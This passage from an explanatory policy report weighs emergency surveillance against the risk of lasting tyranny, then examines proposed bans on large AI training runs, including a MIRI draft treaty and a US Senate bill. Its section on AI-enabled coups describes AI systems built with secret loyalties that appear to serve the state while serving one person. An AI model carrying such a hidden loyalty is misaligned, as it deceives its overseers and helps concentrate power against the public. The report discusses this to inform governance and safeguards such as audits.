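Suppose the police in the recipe case arrest the whole group on the fifth day and seize every copy of the method. That ends the plot, but somebody else could discover the method next year. If the ministers wanted their powers because someone might publish the method, they have much the same reason to keep those powers after the arrests.

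Bostrom says a period of vulnerability begins when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction. It ends when people can afford a protection that works, or when civilization loses the ability to carry out the attack. If neither happens, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable". A new pathogen might stop threatening civilization once factories could make enough vaccine, but Bostrom suspects that nothing similar can protect cities from nuclear weapons.

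In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the philosopher Michael Huemer expects new dangers to keep appearing. He argues that technology gets more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost any of it to do harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything. He doubts that defences will keep up, because destroying things usually costs less than protecting them. During the Cold War, for example, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. Huemer had thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism, but this one led him to consider constant monitoring of everyone, including officials. He ends by asking readers for a better idea.

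Protective technology also gets cheaper and more powerful, and a few examples cannot show that attackers will always have the advantage. But if Huemer is even roughly right, a government that keeps its emergency powers until every dangerous technology is harmless will never give them up.

Constitutions are poorly prepared for emergencies with no end. *Permanent Emergency* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions specify in detail how a government may declare an emergency but include much less about how it must end. A legislature can require a new vote every few months, but if the danger hasn't changed, a conscientious legislator who voted yes the first time has the same reason to vote yes again.

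### Quiet years and secret evidence

Legislators would struggle to learn from experience whether emergency powers were necessary, because a government sees nothing happen whether it has prevented a rare catastrophe or guarded against an imaginary one.

Suppose a country introduces universal surveillance, and ten years pass without an attack.

| What is true | Yearly chance of an attack under surveillance | Chance of ten quiet years |
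|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and surveillance works | 1 per cent | about 90 per cent |
| The danger is real and surveillance is useless | 10 per cent | about 35 per cent |
| There is no danger | 0 | 100 per cent |

Ten quiet years are some evidence against the middle row, but they barely help to distinguish a system that is saving civilization from one that is guarding against nothing. Someone who ruled out the middle row and started out thinking the top and bottom rows equally likely would still give the top row about a 47 per cent chance after ten years. Quiet years are even weaker evidence when the danger is rarer. If an attack has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a useless system will probably go centuries without one.

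Foiled plots are better evidence. If the police in the recipe case found a notebook containing the method, nobody who read it could call the searches a false alarm. But the ministers can't publish the notebook, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a government that keeps justifying harsh measures with secret information might seem dangerously unaccountable. His example is Howard Morland, who published hydrogen bomb secrets in the American magazine *The Progressive* in the late 1970s, although the government went to court to stop him. Morland thought secrecy protected the people who made nuclear weapons from political challenge. Anyone who thought the same about the recipe could do enormous harm by publishing it.

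The ministers could show their evidence to legislators instead. If 300 legislators see it and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. A committee of twelve would lower that to about 6 per cent, but the public would then have to trust those twelve people, who may see only what the intelligence service chooses to show them.

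### Whether protecting the future requires giving up democracy

If the danger is permanent, the institutions that guard against it may have to be permanent too. Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that such institutions would replace democracy even if elections continued. They criticize institutional longtermism, the view that people who design governments and laws should give significant weight to effects in the very distant future. They think it requires permanent institutions, irreversible decisions, authority based on expertise, insulation from voters, and priority for future people over present ones.

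They defend this claim with what they call the Substitution Test. They list four features that make a government democratic, replace each with what they think longtermism needs, and ask whether the result is still a democracy.

| Democratic feature | What would replace it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials regularly need voters to renew their power | Permanent bodies | A Future Generations Council whose members serve for life |
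| Later majorities can undo earlier decisions | Entrenched decisions | AI safety rules that only a 90 per cent majority can change |
| Officials answer to the people who live under their decisions | Officials who serve future people and whom present voters cannot pressure | A board that can overrule today's majority |
| The future stays open to argument | A course that experts set | A panel of AI safety researchers with binding authority over technology |

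A 90 per cent rule would make laws very hard to repeal. In a legislature of 300, any 31 members could keep a law in force against the wishes of the other 269. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that democracies already have some bodies insulated from voters, such as the US Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve. They object to extending this insulation to so much of government that voters have little left to decide. They concede that saving humanity might be worth losing democracy, but want longtermists to admit that their proposals would give democracy up.

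Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think longtermism is more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy than to weaken it. Democracies tend to have better human rights records and fight fewer wars, especially against each other. They also did better in one study Schmidt and Barrett cite, which tried to measure how well governments serve future generations. Schmidt and Barrett stress that nobody knows which values are correct. A society that locks in its values for centuries could lock in the wrong ones, so it has a strong reason to stay free enough to change its mind. One approach they discuss is to make institutions better at improving themselves through experiments and learning, without designing any final arrangement.

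Schmidt and Barrett also consider the argument that very high stakes can override other political values. Longtermists could extend Mittiga's case for authoritarian climate measures to the whole future. Schmidt and Barrett reply that most theorists would deny that a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They add that a perpetual state of emergency "should raise red flags to longtermists", because whoever held emergency powers might keep them forever.

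Gregory and Maheshwari say that their five requirements follow logically from taking the long term seriously, which seems too strong. If reversible institutions protect the future better, a longtermist should want them. An adviser who warns parliament about pandemics would also be useful even if a later parliament could abolish the post.

Their argument is much more convincing when applied to the High-tech Panopticon. If a technology lets any individual kill billions, switching off the surveillance for one parliamentary term might be fatal, so the system would need protection from the next election. Voters could still choose governments, but they could not safely choose one that opposed the Panopticon.

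### Why past tyrannies ended

Voters who cannot remove a government have no remedy if it stops being benevolent. The economist Bryan Caplan treats this as a global danger in its own right in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and he argues that only a small part of the brutality was needed to keep power, while most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

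Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union about seventy. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) explains why such regimes have not lasted longer. Rulers die, so a regime survives only if their successors still believe in it. It could try to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas, but a country that shuts itself off falls dangerously behind freer rivals. Caplan's greatest fears are therefore technology that solves the problem of succession and a move towards world government. A totalitarian world state would have no freer rivals to fall behind, and its future leaders would have no other society to compare it with.

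Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, according to a later Econlib (2008) post. Spread evenly, that is about half a percentage point per century. The chapter also gives estimates of 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government, making unification against the danger "the greater threat".

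Caplan admits that these numbers are guesswork, and says he has never lost sleep over the prospect. His comparison also depends on how small he thought the other dangers were. In the same post he wrote that, of a long list of dangers, only nuclear war gave him pause. Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is more than thirty times Caplan's average for tyranny. Someone who accepts both numbers could take Caplan's warning seriously and still think the other dangers are worse.

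### When the response becomes a risk

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that the world may need international monitoring and enforcement to stop people from misusing powerful technologies, and that totalitarians could later take over the bodies responsible. The organization, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce global risks, does not think lasting totalitarianism is particularly likely.

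Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the harm that efforts to reduce a danger may cause. They note that the UN's climate science panel already counts response risk when assessing climate risk, but think researchers who study human extinction have neglected it. Fear makes it easier to justify strong powers, so fear of extinction could be used to justify extreme ones.

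Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear weapons. Because an attack could arrive within minutes, the United States gave the president alone the power to order a nuclear strike. The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry calls this a "thermonuclear monarchy". The government also built an unprecedented system of military secrecy, which Cremer and Kemp say weakened democratic control but did not clearly slow the spread of the bomb.

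The danger of nuclear war has never ended, and American presidents have kept the power to launch nuclear weapons for about eighty years. But this is weak evidence that lasting emergency powers lead to tyranny, because a president cannot use a nuclear missile to win an election or arrest a journalist, and Americans have continued to vote presidents out of office. Surveillance could help a ruler do both, so a permanent surveillance power is more dangerous to democracy than a permanent launch power, even though nuclear weapons could kill far more people.

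Cremer and Kemp therefore criticize Bostrom's proposal as a possible route to entrenched authoritarian rule. They also object that armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states create many of the worst technologies and would often run the surveillance. They would rather stop dangerous technologies directly. For example, after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the military use of weather modification and seems to have curbed research on it. That ban was relatively easy to accept because the technology had few committed users. A ban on something profitable would need inspectors and penalties, which bring their own response risks.

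Some people trust democracy to act as a fail-safe, since voters are unlikely to approve plans that might kill many of them. The fail-safe is less reliable when a measure mainly hurts other people. Voters who expect the police to detain only members of a distrusted minority may support a system they would never accept for themselves.

### How AI could help a tyrant stay in power

Caplan's account suggests that tyrants depend on other people, who may lose faith or refuse an order. Several recent works examine what would happen if AI could replace those people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Forethought, the research organization that published it, thinks that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies would be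 most likely to use such systems to seize power, and that they could do so even in an established democracy.

The report identifies three main dangers. AI workers could be completely loyal to the head of an institution, whereas human officials might resist an illegal order. Someone could build secret loyalties into an AI system, so that it appeared to serve the state but served that person. A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

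Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law in South Korea failed within hours, partly because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly. A fully automated force that Yoon controlled might have kept legislators out of the National Assembly, where they voted to lift martial law.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could help elected leaders stage a "self-coup" against their own constitution, and that existing dictatorships could become more stable. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a gradual consolidation of power is probably more likely than a coup. It would also be harder to resist, because a government that automated one department a year would never create a single moment of crisis like the night the Korean legislators climbed the fence.

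To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits that look for secret loyalties, sharing the best systems among several institutions, and buying AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. This advice conflicts with a common response to other dangers from AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how governments might respond to AI-assisted terrorism by imposing intense surveillance and letting only a trusted minority use powerful AI. That could easily become an overcorrection that leads to a permanent totalitarian regime. Restricting access reduces the number of potential terrorists, but it also leaves fewer institutions able to stop one that turns on the others.

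All this work is about possibilities, and nobody has yet used AI to seize a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentrated power alone does not show that people would lose control permanently. Anyone who predicts such a loss must also explain why courts, elections, rival institutions and other means of correction would all fail. Goldstein and Salib (2026) think these safeguards would often hold. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that writers who fear permanent catastrophe underestimate how often democratic market societies have avoided predicted crises. Their optimism is reasonable for countries with working institutions, though past success depended partly on soldiers and officials whom AI might replace.

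### Comparing the two dangers

A measure that lowers the chance of a catastrophe but raises the chance of lasting tyranny is worthwhile only if the first effect matters more. In symbols, it passes only if

*a* > *f* · *b* + *c*

- *a* is how much the measure cuts the probability of catastrophe
- *b* is how much it raises the probability of lasting tyranny
- *f* is how bad lasting tyranny is compared with the catastrophe, so that *f* = 1 means equally bad
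- *c* is every other cost, such as lost privacy and wrongful arrests, on the same scale

Suppose a surveillance system cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, tyranny is 0.8 times as bad as catastrophe, and the system has no other downsides. If it raises the probability of tyranny by 0.5 points, the added expected harm is equivalent to a 0.4-point rise in the probability of catastrophe. This exceeds the 0.2-point reduction, so the measure fails. If it raises the probability of tyranny by only 0.2 points, the equivalent rise is 0.16 points and the measure passes. The harm and benefit are equal when the probability of tyranny rises by 0.25 points.

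Small changes in the other figures can reverse the result. If *c* were 0.05 points, the system would fail even when *b* is 0.2. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, a *c* of 0.05 points is as bad as 600,000 deaths. Universal surveillance could plausibly do that much harm if being watched made billions of lives slightly worse.

The value of *f* depends partly on which catastrophe the system prevents. 80,000 Hours takes seriously the view that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse, so *f* could be at least 1 for a system that prevents extinction. If people would recover from the catastrophe within a century, a permanent tyranny could be many times worse. With *f* = 5, the system in the example passes only if *b* is below 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. People who care mainly about those now alive might choose a much lower *f*, since most people survive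 under most tyrannies.

A measure that was right when it began can also become wrong if nobody ends it. Suppose a dangerous technology threatens civilization for twenty years, until somebody invents a defence, and surveillance cuts the risk by 0.2 points over that time. Suppose also that each year of surveillance carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning into lasting tyranny. If the government ends the surveillance after twenty years, *b* is about 0.2 points and the system passes. If the government keeps it for fifty years, *b* is about 0.5 points and the system fails, because the last thirty years add danger without any benefit.

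All these figures are illustrative, and nobody can estimate *b* well. Lührmann and Rooney measured how often democracies started to decline during emergencies, but most such declines do not lead to permanent tyranny, and no government has ever ruled the whole world. Researchers would have to observe hundreds of civilizations that tried the same measure to tell 0.2 points from 0.5 by experience. The formula is still useful because anyone using it who gives a number for *a* must also state what they assume about *b*. It can also rank two measures when neither figure is known. If checks on DNA orders and universal surveillance would reduce a danger by similar amounts, the checks are better because almost nobody could use them to rule a country.

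### Whether it is safer to build the system early

Bostrom replies that *b* might be negative, meaning that building a surveillance system could reduce the total risk of tyranny. If nobody builds one in calm times, a frightened government may build a worse one after the first attack, and a careful early project could prevent that. Even if the project increased the risk somewhat, he adds, the protection might be worth it.

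Suppose a carefully built system has a 1 per cent chance of leading to lasting tyranny, one built in panic has a 10 per cent chance, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis that would cause a panic. Waiting then carries a 2 per cent risk of tyranny (20 per cent of 10 per cent), twice the risk of building carefully now. If the chance of such a crisis were below 10 per cent, waiting would be safer.

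This calculation assumes that the careful system keeps its safeguards. A government that panics could remove them, which would be quicker than building a new system. If there is an even chance of that in a crisis, and the result is as dangerous as a system built in panic, building early also carries a risk of about 2 per cent and loses its advantage. Bostrom himself quotes a warning about cameras that the state installs in every home and switches on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when somebody worse took over. He calls an idle system of this kind "turnkey totalitarianism".

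American experience partly supports the reply. Congress passed the Patriot Act only 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and lawmakers with more time might have written a narrower law. But the United States already had safeguards from a calmer period. In 1978, after inquiries exposed illegal spying on Americans, Congress had created a special court to supervise intelligence surveillance. The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk without that court's approval, which it later received in secret. The court did limit searches of the records, but the older safeguards did not prevent a panicked expansion of surveillance.

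Better technology might make safeguards harder to remove. Bostrom suggests requiring several parties to consent and showing each official only the information they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories. If everything harmless were erased, there would be no archive for a blackmailer or a future secret police to use. But this would not stop a new government from using the system to look for protest organizers instead of pathogens. Replacing human monitors with software would also remove the people most likely to notice the change and refuse to take part.

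Bostrom's argument works better for narrower preparations. Finland passed its Emergency Powers Act nine years before the pandemic, used it for three months, and then gave up the powers. A country could similarly decide now which laboratory orders to screen and which judge would hear secret evidence. A frightened government would then have rules ready, and a later tyrant would gain very little from inheriting them.

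## Enforced bans on large AI training runs

Governments can stop an activity that depends on something rare without watching everyone. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Some people who fear advanced AI therefore want governments to ban large training runs, by force if necessary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early call for such a ban in March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, which he thought was far too little. He argued in *Time* magazine that building a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to shut down the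 large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He later stressed that he meant force used by states to uphold an agreement, not violence by individuals.

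His essay did not say how large a training run had to be to count, who would decide that a country had broken the rules, or how the ban would end.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations). The researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

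| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data for review, uses only approved methods, and waits for American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

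Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would have prohibited it. People could keep using the 50 to 100 existing models already over the limit.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and other checks to confirm that the chips were running permitted models and not training prohibited ones. Any chips they could not verify would have to stay switched off. New chips would be fairly easy to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Existing chips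 would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but admit that clusters of under a hundred may be quite difficult to find.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add other members. Both countries would have to agree to any lasting change in the limits, and other countries could only make recommendations. In an urgent case, the head of the technical staff could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, a form of sunset clause.

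The limits have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in making AI systems do what people intend. The Council decides by consensus, so either country could keep the limits in place by refusing to agree that researchers had met this condition. Johnson's "exit problem", that constitutions cover starting an emergency in more detail than ending one, would apply here too.

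### Enforcement, up to military strikes

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could then request an inspection at 24 hours' notice. The Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft also lets both countries rely on their own spies and satellites.

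If the cheating continued, other countries could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a country could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing chips, or destroying AI hardware in a military strike. The country would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

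Any member could decide on its own to use force, and the Council would review the decision only afterwards. Rossiter wanted someone other than the holders of a power to decide when to use it. Here the two strongest countries would also sit on the Council that judged them, and under the consensus rule neither could be outvoted.

The draft also presumes guilt. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, other countries "shall" assume that it aims to create superintelligence, and nobody would have to prove that intent. This would apply even to a company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no exemption, though proportionality should rule out a missile strike against it.

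Walzer's case for striking first doesn't quite fit, because it requires an enemy who clearly intends harm. A government that secretly trained a huge model would probably expect it to cure diseases or win wars, not kill everyone. Locke's example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading is closer. But his argument depends on people agreeing that there is a fire, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

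The draft lists precedents for the use of force: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are feasible, but not that they will work. None of those targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war that would itself be a civilizational risk, so the threat of force is much more credible against weak countries than against the two that lead in AI.

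### Why a fixed limit would not hold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation required falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years. The draft agreement uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives about 4.2 years.

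A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models every year. If the sixfold estimate is right, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 could train a model as capable as one that took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken just as fast. Under the draft, someone with sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited level. After a year of sixfold progress, the same person could train an equally capable model in four months. To restore the two-year barrier, the authorities would have to cut the permitted cluster to fewer than three chips, and to a single chip after about a year and a half. One H100 cost around $31,000 in 2025, so inspectors would by then be looking for equipment that a small business could buy. They would next have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone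 could do this and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a ban set at that threshold would have allowed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high, so a regulator would need the company's own records.

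He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that controlling chips would slow progress even if it could not stop it. But to keep its limit equally effective, a government has to lower it every year and watch more people, or prevent researchers from finding the improvements. The draft agreement does both. It restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on medical diagnosis, climate models and other specific applications would remain unrestricted.

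Restricting research might greatly slow gains in efficiency. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would improve by about 20 per cent a year, and a hundredfold gain would take 26 years. But progress may not slow that evenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own, and a small group could make another discovery of that kind without warning.

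### What checking would ask of researchers

Scher lists 28 ways to verify that nobody is doing prohibited research, or to make such research less likely. He does not recommend them all, and says some may prove undesirable.

Suppose a researcher used to improve training methods at a large AI company and now works on a permitted project that uses similar techniques. Inspectors could interview her about what she has done since the ban began, perhaps with an official from her own country in the room. She might have to register her plans before starting a study and submit the results for review before publishing. Her work computer would run monitoring software, and she might have to leave her phone outside a secured office. Auditors from the verification authority could work at her company full time. If they suspected her of secret work, an international judge could approve a search of her home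 and files. Undercover officers might offer her a job on an illegal project to see whether she would take it.

Some of these measures have precedents. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a facility's staff. But a research idea, which can fit in a notebook, is harder to inspect than a reactor or a chemical plant. Scher cites a study that found researchers could have developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Bigger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that succeed in small tests fail at full scale.

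Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Whistleblowers also intrude on innocent people much less than searches do. He also lists lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening staff.

He warns that officials could misuse the measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The draft agreement cites American controls on cryptography as a precedent, but those controls also show a milder danger. Until 1996 the United States classed many encryption tools as munitions for export purposes, which held back technology people now use every day to bank and send messages. Officials deciding which AI research "would materially advance" towards superintelligence could make similar mistakes, and nobody would see the useful discoveries they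 had prevented.

### Compared with watching everyone

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would put cameras on 8 billion people. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI. If inspectors monitored 50,000 of them, they would be watching about one person in 160,000. Most other people would notice only that AI systems had stopped improving.

A smaller population also makes false alarms less of a problem. If 50 of the 50,000 researchers broke the rules, the hypothetical detector from the one-in-a-million example would flag about one innocent researcher for each guilty one, compared with about a thousand innocent people for each attacker in that example. An inspector who finds an undeclared data centre also has evidence to show a judge, which an official who suspects a private intention may lack.

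The measures would also be less useful to a tyrant, since a register of AI chips would not help a ruler find protest organizers. But the draft allows chips with a remote off switch, which the Executive Council could use if it could not verify what the chips were doing. As hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, that switch would give its holders considerable power over other countries.

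This favourable comparison assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models are working on. One of his 28 mechanisms would use software to scan everything users ask AI systems, and everything the systems answer, for prohibited research. Companies already scan for some forbidden uses, such as making weapons. If governments required and verified this scanning everywhere, it would monitor everyone who uses a chatbot, even if no human read most of the conversations. A later government could also set the software to look for something else.

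In 2025, Scher and colleagues argued for a halt before anyone trained models that could do much AI research, because controlling the use of such models would require more invasive measures. That point may have passed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A ban that began now would probably have to include some control over how people use existing models, so it would be more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues had in mind.

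### Critics who foresee a surveillance state

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, argued against worldwide controls on AI in 2023. He thought many countries would refuse to join, enforcement would require sweeping surveillance of computing, and an authority strong enough to impose the controls would itself be dangerous.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain able to control it. They argue that monitoring data centres will become less practical as training gets cheaper, and that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer security, so that misuse does less damage.

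The drafters concede that the agreement includes elements governments could abuse, such as centralized computing and the tracking of researchers. They want to reduce the danger by having several countries share control, defining the powers narrowly and making their use transparent. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. That is a weak reassurance, because critics of those practices would object to adding another.

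Their stronger reply is that doing nothing could be worse for liberty. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and little would stop them from ruling permanently. They are claiming that *b* in the earlier formula, the rise in the probability of lasting tyranny, is negative.

Whether that is plausible depends on how powerful AI will become. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, no small group will soon gain such power, and the ban would restrict thousands of people needlessly. If the drafters are right, the inspections are a small burden compared with the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on how slowly hospitals, firms and governments adopt new tools. That is a good reason to expect gradual change in most of the economy, but AI that speeds up AI research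 has its effect inside the laboratory and does not depend on adoption elsewhere.

Both sides agree that limits on data centres weaken as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to rely on resilience, while the drafters see it as a reason to restrict research as well as data centres. The drafters reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be too cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against for resilience to work. But resilience does not have to work against every attack to be worth building, and it would still help if the ban failed.

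### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence that would not have to wait for China. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The two lawmakers introduced it on 23 September, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The Senate bill is S. 5493.

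| | Draft agreement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would impose it | The United States, China and other countries that joined | Congress |
| Limit on training | Prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP | Paused at 10²⁵ FLOP or more |
| When the limit would end | When the Executive Council agreed that the danger had passed | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules |
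| Punishment for individuals | Each country would decide | Up to 20 years in prison |

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. In an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty".

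The summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan reports that the bill itself covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The change from matching human performance to exceeding it could matter very soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as people in all areas.

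By this report's test, the bill is a strict law rather than an emergency power. Nobody would have to declare a crisis, Congress could repeal the law, and courts could review it. But the pause has a weakness common in emergency powers, because it ends with an event rather than on a set date. A president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty.

Reason's Del Schlangen objects that the bill reaches much further than its name suggests. It also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both, so on their description the bill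 would outlaw leading AI systems already in use. The criminal penalties also cover people who break the law recklessly, without intending to.

This objection is serious because it relies on what the sponsors say about current AI. It also conflicts with how they have presented the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Other listed traits include the ability to deceive humans, which almost any chatbot might have under a broad reading. The sponsors could answer that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, and that the only way to do that is to rely on warning signs. Even so, a law meant to prevent human extinction should make clear to a hospital whether its software is illegal.

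A compute limit in FLOP would be much clearer, but it would miss efficient models. A list of dangerous abilities would cover those models, but a developer often cannot tell which abilities a model will have until after training. Combining such a list with long prison terms for recklessness could deter people from lawful work. By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The existing bill mentions this process, called recursive self-improvement, once and does not define it, so a narrower bill would still need a careful definition.

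A ban in one country may also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders has urged President Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. Six months could be valuable during such talks, but the drafters think safety might require decades.

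The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) notes. Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

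### Would a ban override voters or obey them?

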